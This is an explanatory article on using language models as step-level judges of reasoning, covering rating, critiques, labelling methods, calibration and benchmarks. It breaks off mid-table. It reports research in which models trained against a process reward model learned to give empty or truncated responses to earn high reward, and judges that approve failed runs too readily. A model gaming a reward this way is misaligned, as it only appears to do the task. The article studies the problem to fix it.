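# Using a language model to judge reasoning steps by rating, critique, pairwise comparison and error injection

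## What it means to judge a single reasoning step

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a mathematics problem. Language-model agents, which act through tools such as a search engine, similarly leave a record of their actions in order. The easiest way to grade such a record is to compare only the final answer with the known one. A step-level judge is a language model prompted to assess each step instead, given the problem and the steps before it.

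Researchers get such judgements in four main ways. They can ask the model to rate a step, to write a critique and then give a verdict, or to choose between two candidate next steps. They can also have a model put a wrong step into a correct solution, so that they know in advance where the error is.

Individual steps are worth judging because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics read solutions whose final answers were correct. They found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of these solutions on grade-school problems and in 51.8 percent on the hardest, Olympiad-level set.

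### What counts as a step

Take a small problem. A shop cuts the price of a $50 coat by 20 percent and then adds 10 percent tax. What does the customer pay? A model writes:

1. The discount is $10.
2. The price is $40.
3. The tax is 10 percent of $50, or $5.
4. The total is $45.

The right answer is $44, because the tax on a $40 coat is $4. The first error is in step 3, which does the arithmetic correctly but takes the percentage of the wrong amount. Step 4 then adds 40 and 5 correctly, but its total is wrong because the tax from step 3 is wrong.

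A step is one marked segment of a solution or agent run, and someone has to choose where each segment begins and ends. If a segment combines a correct step with an incorrect one, the judge has to assess something that is half right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by training their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues told the models to wrap each step in tags.

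Zheng and colleagues worked with solutions from twelve models. Some models broke their text into many short, incomplete pieces, while others packed several deductions into one long paragraph. So the team removed every line break and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones between logical steps. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases, and the team threw out any solution whose final answer changed. For an agent, the natural unit is the action. In *PRO-Step* (2026), where the agent looks things up before it answers, a step is a search, a piece of reasoning or an answer.

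### What the judgements are for

The most common use of step judgments is to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check every step in a set of 860,000 solutions and trained a PRM on the verdicts. The trained PRM can score a whole solution in one pass. Its scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which step data train a PRM, the PRM improves the reasoning model, and the improved model produces new data.

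Step scores also guide search. In the simplest version, best-of-N, a model writes N complete solutions and the scorer picks one, which requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores together, while Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take the lowest. If the coat solution scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product would be about 0.36 and the minimum 0.5. The product falls with every extra step that scores below 1, so it penalises long solutions. Search can also use scores for unfinished solutions. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a PRM scores all the partial paths at each stage and the search continues from the best three.

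The remaining use of a judge is to filter training data. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the judge and a second labelling method placed the error at the same step. This left about 40 percent of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

How much a mistake matters depends on how the judgment is used. A false alarm, in which the judge marks a correct step as wrong, removes only one example out of hundreds of thousands when the judge is filtering a dataset. In a search that keeps three paths, a false alarm can discard the only good one.

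### Correct, useful, or better than the alternative

"Is this step good?" can mean at least three things. Suppose step 2 of the coat solution had read "The coat cost $50 before the discount." This is true but brings the solver no closer to the answer, so a judge who checks correctness would pass it, but one who looks for progress may not.

PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, shows how easily a step's correctness can be confused with its progress towards the solution. The labelling instructions from Lightman and colleagues, who released the data, define a step as neutral if it is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also moves towards the solution, and negative otherwise. The main text of their paper instead uses neutral for ambiguous steps, such as those that are "subtly misleading". Counting neutral steps as positive, as Zheng and colleagues did when they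 trained a PRM on the data, mostly trains for correctness, while counting them as negative also trains for progress.

*VersaPRM* (2025) separates the two more explicitly. Its rubric reserves GOOD for steps that are correct, verifiable, appropriate and headed in a sensible direction, and gives OK to steps that are correct but redundant or only partly helpful. The third label, BAD, covers steps that would take extensive effort to verify as well as false ones, so a true but difficult claim can be labeled BAD.

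Correctness is harder to apply to an agent's steps, because some of them, such as search queries, are neither true nor false. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that earlier work on agents has had to estimate the quality of an action from the eventual outcome of the run. Usefulness is hard to label directly, though. An audit in *PRO-Step* compared the paper's step labels, which the model QwQ-32B supplied, with a frontier model's. Agreement was high on answer steps, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), and lower on searches, at 0.52. It was 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether the step added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the last figure is uncertain, but it is low enough to be a concern for anyone who plans to ask a judge whether a step helps.

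The third question is which of two candidate steps is better, such as "the tax is 10 percent of $40" or "the tax is 10 percent of $50" after step 2. Here the better step is also the correct one, but a comparison ranks one step above the other even when both are wrong or both are right. A PRM that learns from comparisons has the same limitation. In the standard form, the probability that step u beats step v is σ(f(u) − f(v)), where f is the model's score for a step and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of −4 and −5. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, training doesn't set a score below which a step is wrong.

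### The step after the error

Step 4 of the coat solution is a carried-forward error, meaning that the step is valid in itself but builds on an earlier wrong step. Conventions differ on whether to call such a step wrong.

Lightman and colleagues mostly left such steps unlabelled, because annotators stopped at the first negative step in all but an early phase of the project. Zheng and colleagues also ask only for the first error. They argue that a step derived from a false premise can make sense and still be on a wrong path. Under both schemes, step 4 gets no label.

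In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators find the first significant error, and every later step counts as incorrect. Under this rule step 4 is incorrect, and it would be even if the model had corrected its mistake there by writing "the tax should be on $40, so the total is $44". The *VersaPRM* rubric, by contrast, allows a GOOD step to correct an earlier mistake.

Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it derives from a wrong step, even if its own computation is sound. They take this strict rule from mathematics competitions, where full marks require the entire solution to be correct. In an example from their instructions to annotators, a solver claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, and both steps are wrong. Many schoolteachers would instead give credit for the second step, a practice known as "error carried forward".

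The choice of rule changes which judge scores better. Suppose judge A flags only step 3, and judge B flags steps 3 and 4. Under the strict rule, B is perfect and A has missed half of the wrong steps. Under the schoolteacher's rule, A is perfect and B has raised a false alarm on one of three correct steps. So the designer has to choose the rule before anyone collects labels, and also give it to the judge. Pandit and colleagues instruct the judge in the prompt to treat any step based on an earlier error as incorrect.

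### Where the reference labels come from

Checking whether a judge is right about a step requires a label from a source other than the judge. *LeanPRM* (2026), which checks proofs with formal software, notes that step labels for training still come mostly from human annotators and the outcomes of sampled continuations.

PRM800K is the classic set of human labels, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, annotators had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time on a 30-question screening test. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route to the answer. Lightman and colleagues selected solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current PRM rated highly, because such a solution must contain at least one step that the PRM scored incorrectly. The dataset therefore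 contains many plausible errors and is not a representative sample of the model's solutions.

Monte Carlo estimation labels steps without an annotator. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut the solution off after the step, have a model (the "completer") write N continuations from there, and compare each final answer with the known one. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that do. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step to build their training data, as did Zhang and colleagues.

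The coat example shows how this method can label a wrong step as correct. Suppose we cut the solution off after step 3 and sample eight continuations. Seven keep the $5 tax and end at $45. The eighth recomputes the tax on $40 and ends at the correct answer, $44. Because one continuation is correct, the hard label for step 3 is 1, even though the step is wrong. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that are correct, 0.125.

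Labelling a step by its continuations can also mark a correct step as wrong. Step 2 is correct, but if a weak completer that always taxes the original price continues the solution from there, all eight continuations end at the wrong answer, $45, and both labels are 0. The same completer also gives step 1 a 0, so the first error appears to be at step 1, two steps before the actual one.

Sampling more continuations does not solve the problem. If each continuation has a 10 percent chance of recovering from a wrong step, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − 0.9^N, or 34 percent with four continuations and 57 percent with eight. When Wang and colleagues checked their hard labels against 160 steps they had labelled by hand, accuracy reached 86 percent with four continuations and declined with more, which they attributed to false positives. Those steps came from grade-school problems,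 where right answers seldom follow wrong reasoning, so accuracy is probably lower on harder problems. The soft label avoids the all-or-nothing rule, but it cannot distinguish a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten from a correct step on a hard problem that it finishes one time in ten. Both have an expected soft label of 0.1, however many continuations one samples.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to a confusion of two quantities. Monte Carlo estimation predicts whether a given completer will reach the answer, while a PRM is supposed to measure whether the step is correct now. Comparing a step with the one before it helps somewhat. The bug-exposing work labels most steps by their progress relative to earlier steps, and its researchers checked 450 of these labels by hand and found 404 correct. But every version of the method needs a known final answer, which a proof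 doesn't have. *ScalePRM* (2025) avoids this requirement by having a model verify each step several times and combining the verdicts, so the labels come from a step-level judge.

### How researchers test a judge

The standard test since December 2024 has been ProcessBench. It has 3,400 solutions, 400 to grade-school problems and 3,000 to competition and Olympiad problems, all from Qwen and Llama models of that period. The judge reads a problem and a solution and returns the index of the first wrong step, counted from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. In the coat example, the right output is 2 because the first wrong step is step 3.

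Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same result. If three still didn't agree, the team dropped the solution, which happened about 30 percent of the time. Dropping these solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test somewhat easier than real work, because it removes the cases that split the experts.

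Scoring uses two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step; an answer of 3 for the coat earns nothing. The other is the share of fully correct solutions for which it returns −1. The ProcessBench F1 is their harmonic mean. A judge with 60 percent on faulty solutions and 90 percent on correct ones gets

F1 = 2 × 60 × 90 / (60 + 90) = 72,

a little below the plain average of 75. The gap widens as the judge becomes lopsided. One that approves everything has accuracies of 0 and 100, which average to 50 but give an F1 of 0.

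This measure can also be used to compare sources of labels. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on Monte Carlo labels and another on a judge's labels for the same 860,000 solutions, and a third on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. The average F1 was 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels, 46.5 with the judge's and 56.5 with the human ones. The Monte Carlo version scored highest on grade-school problems, so its lower average comes from the harder sets. It was also slightly better than the others on average at picking the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer, which fits the idea that it had learned to forecast answers.

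ProcessBench does not test judgments of steps after the first error, and Pandit and colleagues count only about 10 percent of its questions as open-ended. Their benchmark, Hard2Verify, addresses both gaps. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. They kept 200 solutions, containing 1,860 steps. Of these, 78.5 percent are open-ended, so a judge cannot rely on knowing the answer. Grading one solution took an annotator 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. A step must be adequately justified as well as true, so if a solution covers a second case "by a similar argument", the annotator has to check that the argument applies there.

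The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. Because of the strict rule, the 780 include carried-forward errors, and a long proof with an early mistake can contribute many of them.

Judges must label every step, say whether the whole solution is correct, and find the first error. Suppose a judge passes the first three steps of the coat solution and rejects the fourth. It labels three of the four steps correctly and recognizes that the solution is wrong, but it misplaces the first error. The main score for each of the three tasks is Balanced F1, which has the same formula as the ProcessBench score. For step labelling, it combines the share of wrong steps caught with the share of correct steps passed.

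First-error results from ProcessBench and Hard2Verify are roughly comparable, because the treatment of carried-forward errors cannot change which error comes first. One PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems and stronger solution-writers, and it requires full justification, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

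## Rating a step directly with a number or a label

The simplest way to use a step-level judge is to show it the problem and the solution so far and ask for a verdict, with no reasoning written first. For step 3 of the coat solution, the prompt might read:

> Problem: A shop cuts the price of a $50 coat by 20 percent and then adds 10 percent tax. What does the customer pay?
>
> Earlier steps: 1. The discount is $10. 2. The price is $40.
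>
> Step to judge: 3. The tax is 10 percent of $50, or $5.
>
> Is this step correct? Answer only "yes" or "no".

The judge should answer "no". A designer who wants a number can change the last line to "Give the probability that this step is correct, from 0 to 1, and nothing else." A good judge would then write something like 0.1.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to act as a strict judge and answer only "+" or "−". It also tells the model to mark every step after the first wrong one as wrong, as *AutoPRM* does.

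A judge can also choose among three marks, +1, 0 and −1, much as in PRM800K, with 0 for a correct step that doesn't advance the solution. The designer can score the whole solution by averaging the marks, with full credit for +1, half for 0 and none for −1. The coat solution, marked +1, +1, −1, −1, scores 0.5. But this average can rank a flawed solution above a correct one. A ten-step solution with nine useful steps and one fatal error scores 0.9, while a fully correct one with four useful steps and six trivial ones scores 0.7. The designer should therefore add a separate check on the final answer, with enough weight to override the average.

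### Written numbers and token probabilities

The judge can write a numerical score, such as "0.8", or the designer can use as the score the probability that the judge outputs "yes".

The second way works because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and these scores determine the probabilities. If q_yes and q_no are the logits of "yes" and "no", the rating is

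r = exp(q_yes) / (exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no)).

Suppose the model's logits after step 3 are q_yes = 1 and q_no = 2. Then the rating is r = 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39) = 0.27. Logits of 11 and 12 would give the same rating, because only their difference matters.

The formula ignores every token except "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 30 percent, "no" 50 percent and everything else 20 percent, the rating is 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38, which is reasonable. But if the model was about to begin a sentence with "The", it might give "yes" only 0.3 percent and "no" 0.1 percent. The rating would then be 0.75, based on just 0.4 percent of the probability. So it's worth checking that the two permitted answers take up most of the probability.

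Any chat service can return a written number, but the formula needs the model's token probabilities. These are available to anyone who runs an open-weight model, and to users of a hosted model if its operator provides them. Otherwise, users can ask the same yes-or-no question several times and take the share of "yes" answers as the score, though eight samples allow only nine possible scores.

Written ratings tend to bunch on a few values, partly because the judge outputs only one number and its probabilities for the others are lost. Suppose that on a scale of 1 to 10 a judge gives "9" a probability of 55 percent, "7" 25 percent and "3" 20 percent for one step, and "9" 95 percent and "7" 5 percent for another. If it always writes the most probable number, it writes 9 for both, although 9 was much more probable for the second. Averaging the numbers, weighted by their probabilities, gives the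 first step 7.3 and the second 8.9. G-Eval, an earlier evaluator that Gadetsky and colleagues discuss, takes this kind of average to get smoother scores, so it also needs access to the probabilities.

A model's ratings can bunch heavily at one end of the scale. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) asked a model to rate web agents' runs from 1 to 10, then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. Of these scores, 74 percent fell in the top tenth of the scale and another 10 percent in the bottom tenth, although the agent had failed in about half of the runs.

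### The case for direct rating

In direct rating, the judge produces only one short output per step and doesn't need a second candidate for comparison. Each step's score can be used immediately for search, training or filtering. Unlike Monte Carlo estimation, direct rating doesn't require a known final answer.

Token probabilities make direct rating even easier. One can place a "+" after each step of a finished solution, run the model once over the whole text, and compare the probabilities of "+" and "−" at each mark. Gadetsky and colleagues built a training method on these probabilities, and their method is probably the strongest evidence for direct rating.

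### Training a PRM on a model's own probabilities

The method starts by scoring each possible position of the first error. For a first error at step 3, it multiplies the probability of "+" at steps 1 and 2 by the probability of "−" at step 3. (The paper adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking.) Suppose the model's probabilities of "+" for the four coat steps are 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The candidates then score as follows:

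- error at step 1: 0.05
- error at step 2: 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095
- error at step 3: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.513
- error at step 4: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.103
- no error: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.239

The scores add up to 1, and step 3 has the highest. This method used alone is an ordinary prompted judge, which Gadetsky and colleagues use as their baseline.

Their own method judges many solutions together. They join about 13 solutions, each marked with a proposed error position, into one long text, so that the model scores later solutions with the earlier ones as examples. They then train a PRM, built on the same model, to propose error positions that give the whole batch a high score. The training uses the solutions in PRM800K but no human labels or final answers.

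The joint score can become very high when every solution in the batch has the same label, such as "no error" or "error at step 1", whatever the solutions contain. To discourage this, Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than roughly three quarters of the batch has one of those two labels.

They tested both versions on ProcessBench with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the underlying model. The table shows the accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct solutions, both in percent, and the F1.

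| Problem set | Judge: faulty / correct | Judge: F1 | PRM: faulty / correct | PRM: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 37 / 75 | 49.8 | 44 / 89 | 58.3 |
| MATH (competition) | 33 / 61 | 42.8 | 41 / 72 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22 / 46 | 29.4 | 35 / 55 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 19 / 44 | 26.6 | 34 / 48 | 39.8 |

Training raised F1 on every set, most of all on the two hardest, and the average rose from about 37 to 48. That is still well below the best PRMs trained with labels. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives a published average of 73.5 for one of these, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is half the judge's size. The judge is also built on a small model from 2024, so the table doesn't show what a current frontier model would score.

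The judge's low pass rate on correct solutions may come partly from the scoring rule. Suppose a correct solution has ten steps and the model gives each one a 0.8 probability of "+". "No error" scores 0.8 to the tenth power, or 0.11, while "error at step 1" scores 0.2, so the judge rejects the solution. A rule that rejected only steps rated below 0.5 would accept all ten.

When used to pick the best of eight solutions, the PRM did about as well as nine PRMs trained with step or answer labels. Its accuracy averaged 60.1 percent on three benchmarks, against 60.0 to 60.8 for the others. The test hardly separates any of them, since a perfect selector would have reached 69.1. The PRM's gain over majority voting was largest for the weakest solver, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at up to 6.9 points with 256 samples. With larger solvers, majority voting was highly competitive.

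More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged about 47 percent when trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from the unsupervised PRM, and 43 percent with rewards from checking final answers. Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a PRM of the same design on the human labels, and it did worse as a reward. Models trained against it soon learned to give empty or meaningless responses, which it scored highly. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high reward without doing the task. It happened within 50 training iterations with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while neither Math model did it at any point in training with the unsupervised PRM.

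The unsupervised PRM failed on a third model, Qwen2.5-7B. After about 100 iterations, the model began to write one correct opening step and stop. In the coat problem, that would be like answering only "The discount is $10." The PRM rated only correctness, so it gave such responses scores of 0.94 to 0.99 even though they were unfinished. The training method judged a response roughly by its lowest-scoring step, so a response with one correct step had no weaker step to lower its score.

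### What a score of 0.7 means

A score of 0.7 could be the probability that the step is correct, a measure of the step's quality, or the chance that the solution will end at the right answer. These values can differ widely for the same step. Step 3 of the coat solution is wrong, so its probability of being correct should be close to 0, but a judge asked to "rate this step" might still give it 0.7 for its sound arithmetic. Its estimated chance of final success was 0.125 in the earlier Monte Carlo example.

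Gadetsky and colleagues rate whether a step is correct, and note that other researchers define a process reward model (PRM) as predicting the chance of final success. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses the second definition and finds that leading PRMs often overestimate that chance. Both definitions are legitimate, but a designer has to pick one before checking whether the scores are accurate.

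A judge of correctness is calibrated if about 70 percent of the steps it scores near 0.7 are correct, about 90 percent of those it scores near 0.9, and so on. A score for merit alone can't be calibrated in this sense, because there is no outcome to count as right or wrong.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Scores are grouped into bins, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean score and its fraction of correct steps, weighted by the number of steps in the bin. Suppose a judge scores 60 steps at 0.9, of which 45 are correct, and 40 steps at 0.3, of which 12 are correct. The fractions of correct steps are 0.75 and 0.3, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

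A low ECE doesn't make a judge useful. Of those 100 steps, 57 are correct, so a judge that answered 0.57 every time would have an ECE of 0 without distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* makes this point and relies on measures that also reward informative scores, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The judge in the example gets 0.21, which is better than the constant answer's 0.245.

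In a search, overestimates may matter more than underestimates, because they cause the search to keep exploring bad paths. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore adds a version of the Brier score that counts only the cases where the prediction was too high. This score compares predictions with Monte Carlo estimates, so it tests them as predictions of the chance of final success.

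A small set of labelled steps is often enough to correct poor calibration. One measures how often steps with each score are correct and adjusts the scores to match. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* did this for a judge that answers "is step k correct?" on ProcessBench, and 100 labels reduced its ECE from 0.073 to 0.011. An adjustment fitted in one domain also worked in others, except code.

Calibrating a rating to the chance of final success is harder, because that chance depends on which model finishes the solution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tested one PRM on solutions from six models. Recalibration helped most with the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, on AIME competition problems.

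Even a calibrated score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) has the PRM output two numbers, an estimated chance of success and a measure of how tightly its belief is concentrated around that estimate. The second number would distinguish a confident 0.5 from one that is little more than a guess.

### Turning scores into labels

To filter data or reject a step, a designer needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. The four coat scores used earlier were 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 rejects none of the steps, 0.5 rejects step 3, and 0.8 rejects steps 3 and 4. Raising the threshold catches more wrong steps but also causes more false alarms.

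If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is relative to the other. If passing a wrong step is four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, a step with score r has an expected loss of 4 × (1 − r) when passed and r when rejected, so rejecting is better whenever r is below 0.8. If the scores are uncalibrated, this calculation is unreliable, and one has to find the threshold by trying several on labelled steps.

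Some uses need only a ranking. *Know What You Don't Know* points out that a transformation which keeps scores in order can change their calibration without changing the ranking. This is true for single steps, and for whole solutions compared by their lowest step score, but the ranking can change if solutions are compared by the product of their step scores. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has a product of 0.45, so it ranks above one with two scores of 0.66, whose product is about 0.44. If recalibration lowers 0.5 to 0.3 and leaves the other scores alone, the steps stay in the same order, but the first solution's product falls to 0.27 and it ranks below the second.

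### Judges that approve too readily

Calibration can't separate items that the judge scored the same. Andrade and colleagues calibrated their judge's written scores, fitting the adjustment on 605 agent runs and testing it on the rest. The judge recognised 92 percent of successful runs both before and after the adjustment, and the share of failures it recognised rose only from 37 to 40 percent. Most runs had nearly the same score, so the adjustment moved them all to the same new value.

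Repeated sampling worked better. Andrade and colleagues asked the judge for a label eight times per run, used the share of "success" answers as the score, and calibrated that score. With the threshold tuned on the training runs, the judge recognised 77 percent of successes and 68 percent of failures. With a threshold of 0.5, it recognised 86 percent of successes and 57 percent of failures, so much of the improvement in catching failures depended on the threshold. They call these conditions close to ideal because they had reliable labels and tested on the same kind of task.

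The underlying problem is what they call agreement bias, the judge's tendency to approve whatever it is shown. Their study covers about 1,300 tasks in web browsing, desktop computing and robotics, and its judges assess whole runs, often from screenshots. On the web and desktop tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 94 percent of successes but only 55 percent of failures. GPT-5 was more balanced, recognising 86 percent of successes and 78 percent of failures. The bias was worse when the judge was weaker than the agent, and it persisted when the two came from different model families. They suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible, since it can reward answers that people like as well as answers that are accurate.

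Changing the scale made only a modest difference. The tests covered 28 scoring templates, including numbers from 1 to 10, lists of true-or-false statements, and verbal labels with two, three or more levels, and also varied the wording and order of the options. Scores stayed near the top throughout, and the judge rarely chose "uncertain" when offered it. Verbal labels gave slightly more balanced results than numbers. Adding a third label, "partial success", also helped. The judge recognised 47 percent of failures on web tasks with three labels, compared with 36 percent with two. Using more than three levels made no meaningful difference.

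In these tests the judge usually wrote out some reasoning before its verdict, so its verdicts weren't strictly direct ratings. It recognised 47 percent of failures on web tasks with the reasoning and 44 percent without it, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on whether the judge writes out its reasoning first.

It is less clear whether judges also approve too readily when they rate single steps of mathematics. The prompted judge that Gadetsky and colleagues used as a baseline made the opposite mistake, wrongly finding an error in more than half of the correct Olympiad-level solutions. But its prompt told it to be strict, and its scoring rule could make it more likely to find an error in a long solution. A designer should measure both missed errors and false alarms on the actual task instead of assuming that the judge is too lenient or too strict.

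As a remedy, Andrade and colleagues propose self-grounded verification, in which the model describes how a task of this kind is normally done before it sees the agent's run, then uses that description to judge the run. On web tasks, this raised the share of failures recognised from 47 to 71 percent but lowered the share of successes recognised from 90 to 84 percent. In the coat example, the model would explain how sales tax applies to a discounted price before seeing step 3, though the study didn't test single steps. The model needs to write the description before it sees the run. When it wrote the description and verdict in one response, with the run already in view, it recognised only 49 percent of failures, partly because its description tended to fit what the agent had done.

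## Asking for a critique before the verdict

A judge that must answer in one word can't write out its working. To reject step 3 of the coat solution, it has to recognise that the tax applies to the $40 sale price before it writes anything. If it writes a critique first, it can calculate that 10 percent of $40 is $4 and compare that with the solution's $5. Each word a language model produces depends on the text so far, so this calculation can influence the verdict. Researchers call a judge that writes a critique first a critic.

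### The ProcessBench prompt

Zheng and colleagues wrote a short critic prompt for ProcessBench, and later teams have reused or adapted it. The prompt begins with the problem and the solution, with the solution's paragraphs tagged and numbered from 0. Next is an instruction to "review and critique the solution paragraph by paragraph" and return the usual ProcessBench answer, the index of the first error or −1. The answer goes inside a box command, a common format for final answers in mathematics, so that a program can extract it.

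The prompt contains no reference solution, although the human annotators had one. It also doesn't define "error", whereas the annotators worked from four broad types: mathematical mistakes, invalid logic, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justification. A critic given only the prompt has no rule for whether a gap in the justification counts as an error.

*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports another problem with this prompt, which is that models tended to give the index without any reasoning, turning the critique back into a direct rating. Its version tells the critic to critique each step before giving the index, and to stop at the first error. The new wording didn't clearly improve accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged 52.4 on ProcessBench with it, compared with 58.5 for a single critique under the original prompt. The two teams sampled the model's text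 differently, so the gap may not come from the wording.

### Checking a step or repeating it

For the coat solution, whose four steps become paragraphs 0 to 3, a good critique might read:

> Paragraph 0: 20 percent of $50 is $10. Correct.
>
> Paragraph 1: $50 − $10 = $40. Correct.
>
> Paragraph 2: The customer is buying the coat for $40, so the tax should be 10 percent of $40, which is $4. The solution takes 10 percent of the original $50. This is an error.
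>
> Answer: 2

A poor critique can look just as thorough:

> Paragraph 0: 20 percent of $50 is $10. Correct.
>
> Paragraph 1: $50 − $10 = $40. Correct.
>
> Paragraph 2: 10 percent of $50 is $5. Correct.
>
> Paragraph 3: $40 + $5 = $45. Correct.
>
> Answer: −1

Every calculation in the poor critique is right, but the critic took the $50 from the solution and checked only the multiplication, so it could not have found the mistake. In the good critique, the critic goes back to the problem and works out which amount the tax applies to.

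Yang and colleagues found that critiques often followed the logic of the original step and repeated similar calculations, and that they were relatively inaccurate on wrong steps. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this behavior "rubber-stamping".

A critic can avoid it by testing a claim in a way that the solution did not. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a solution uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The critic, QwQ-32B-Preview, first tries to recall the correct identity and fails. It then tries θ = 30°. The cosine of 150° is −√3/2 and the cosine of 30° is √3/2, so the rule is false, and the critic correctly identifies the paragraph containing the error.

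### One critique of the solution or one for each step

With the ProcessBench prompt, the judge writes a single critique of the whole solution. The alternative is to call the judge once per step, which takes four calls for the coat example. The first error is then the first step that the judge rejects.

Yang and colleagues produced training data with a separate call for each step because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote too little about each one when it reviewed a whole solution at once. Each call gave the model the full solution but asked it to assess only one step. The model had to check that step against the problem and the earlier steps, and to recheck any calculation. A transitional remark counted as correct if it left out nothing important.

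Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, give their judge the problem, the steps so far and one new step, but hide the later steps. They prompt it to state the step's purpose, verify the logic and calculations, and end with "Positive" or "Negative". This design also works while a solution is still being written. When the solution is finished, showing all of it has an advantage, since a later contradiction can expose an earlier mistake.

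When a judge critiques each step separately, the critiques depend heavily on where the steps begin and end. Xiong and colleagues found that splitting at blank lines often put a sentence in one step and its equation in the next, so the judge saw incomplete steps. They trained the solution-writing model to mark its own steps, each with a single purpose. This cut the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model without changing its accuracy on mathematics problems. In a test with a smaller model, judges trained on these steps scored 36.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.4 for judges trained on steps split at blank lines.

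### The case for critiques

Supporters of asking for a critique first argue mainly that it makes the verdict more accurate. Gadetsky and colleagues' direct-rating baseline averaged about 37 on ProcessBench with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Zheng and colleagues prompted the same model as a critic, and it averaged about 50 with a single critique per solution. The prompts and scoring rules also differed, so the written critique may not account for the whole gap. Xiong and colleagues made a closer comparison and found that their 7B judge scored 60.5 with written reasoning and 47.9 without it.

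These gains are much larger than the three points that Andrade and colleagues saw from written reasoning on web tasks. This may be because a critic can recalculate a tax or test an identity, but can't repeat an agent's web session to see what happened.

A critique also gives people something to inspect. If a judge returns −1 for the coat solution, or rates step 3 at 0.9, nobody can tell from the score what it missed. The poor critique above shows that the judge never checked which price the tax applies to. A designer who reads twenty such critiques may find a pattern in the errors and can change the prompt.

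A critique can also help the solver correct its work. A comment such as "the tax should be on $40" identifies the correction, so the solver doesn't have to look for the mistake as it would after "Step 3 is wrong." Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote solutions, their trained critic reviewed them, and the solver revised those that the critic rejected. Accuracy rose from 77 to 82 percent. The revisions corrected 7 percent of all solutions and changed another 2 percent from right to wrong. The critic had 7 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the solver.

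A weak critic can lower accuracy. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reviewed its own solutions to the same problems, revision fixed 0.8 percent of them, but false alarms turned 2.6 percent from right to wrong. Its accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 percent.

### How prompted critics compared with PRMs

In December 2024, ProcessBench provided the first large comparison between prompted critics and PRMs. The table gives the average F1 over its four problem sets.

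| Judge | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
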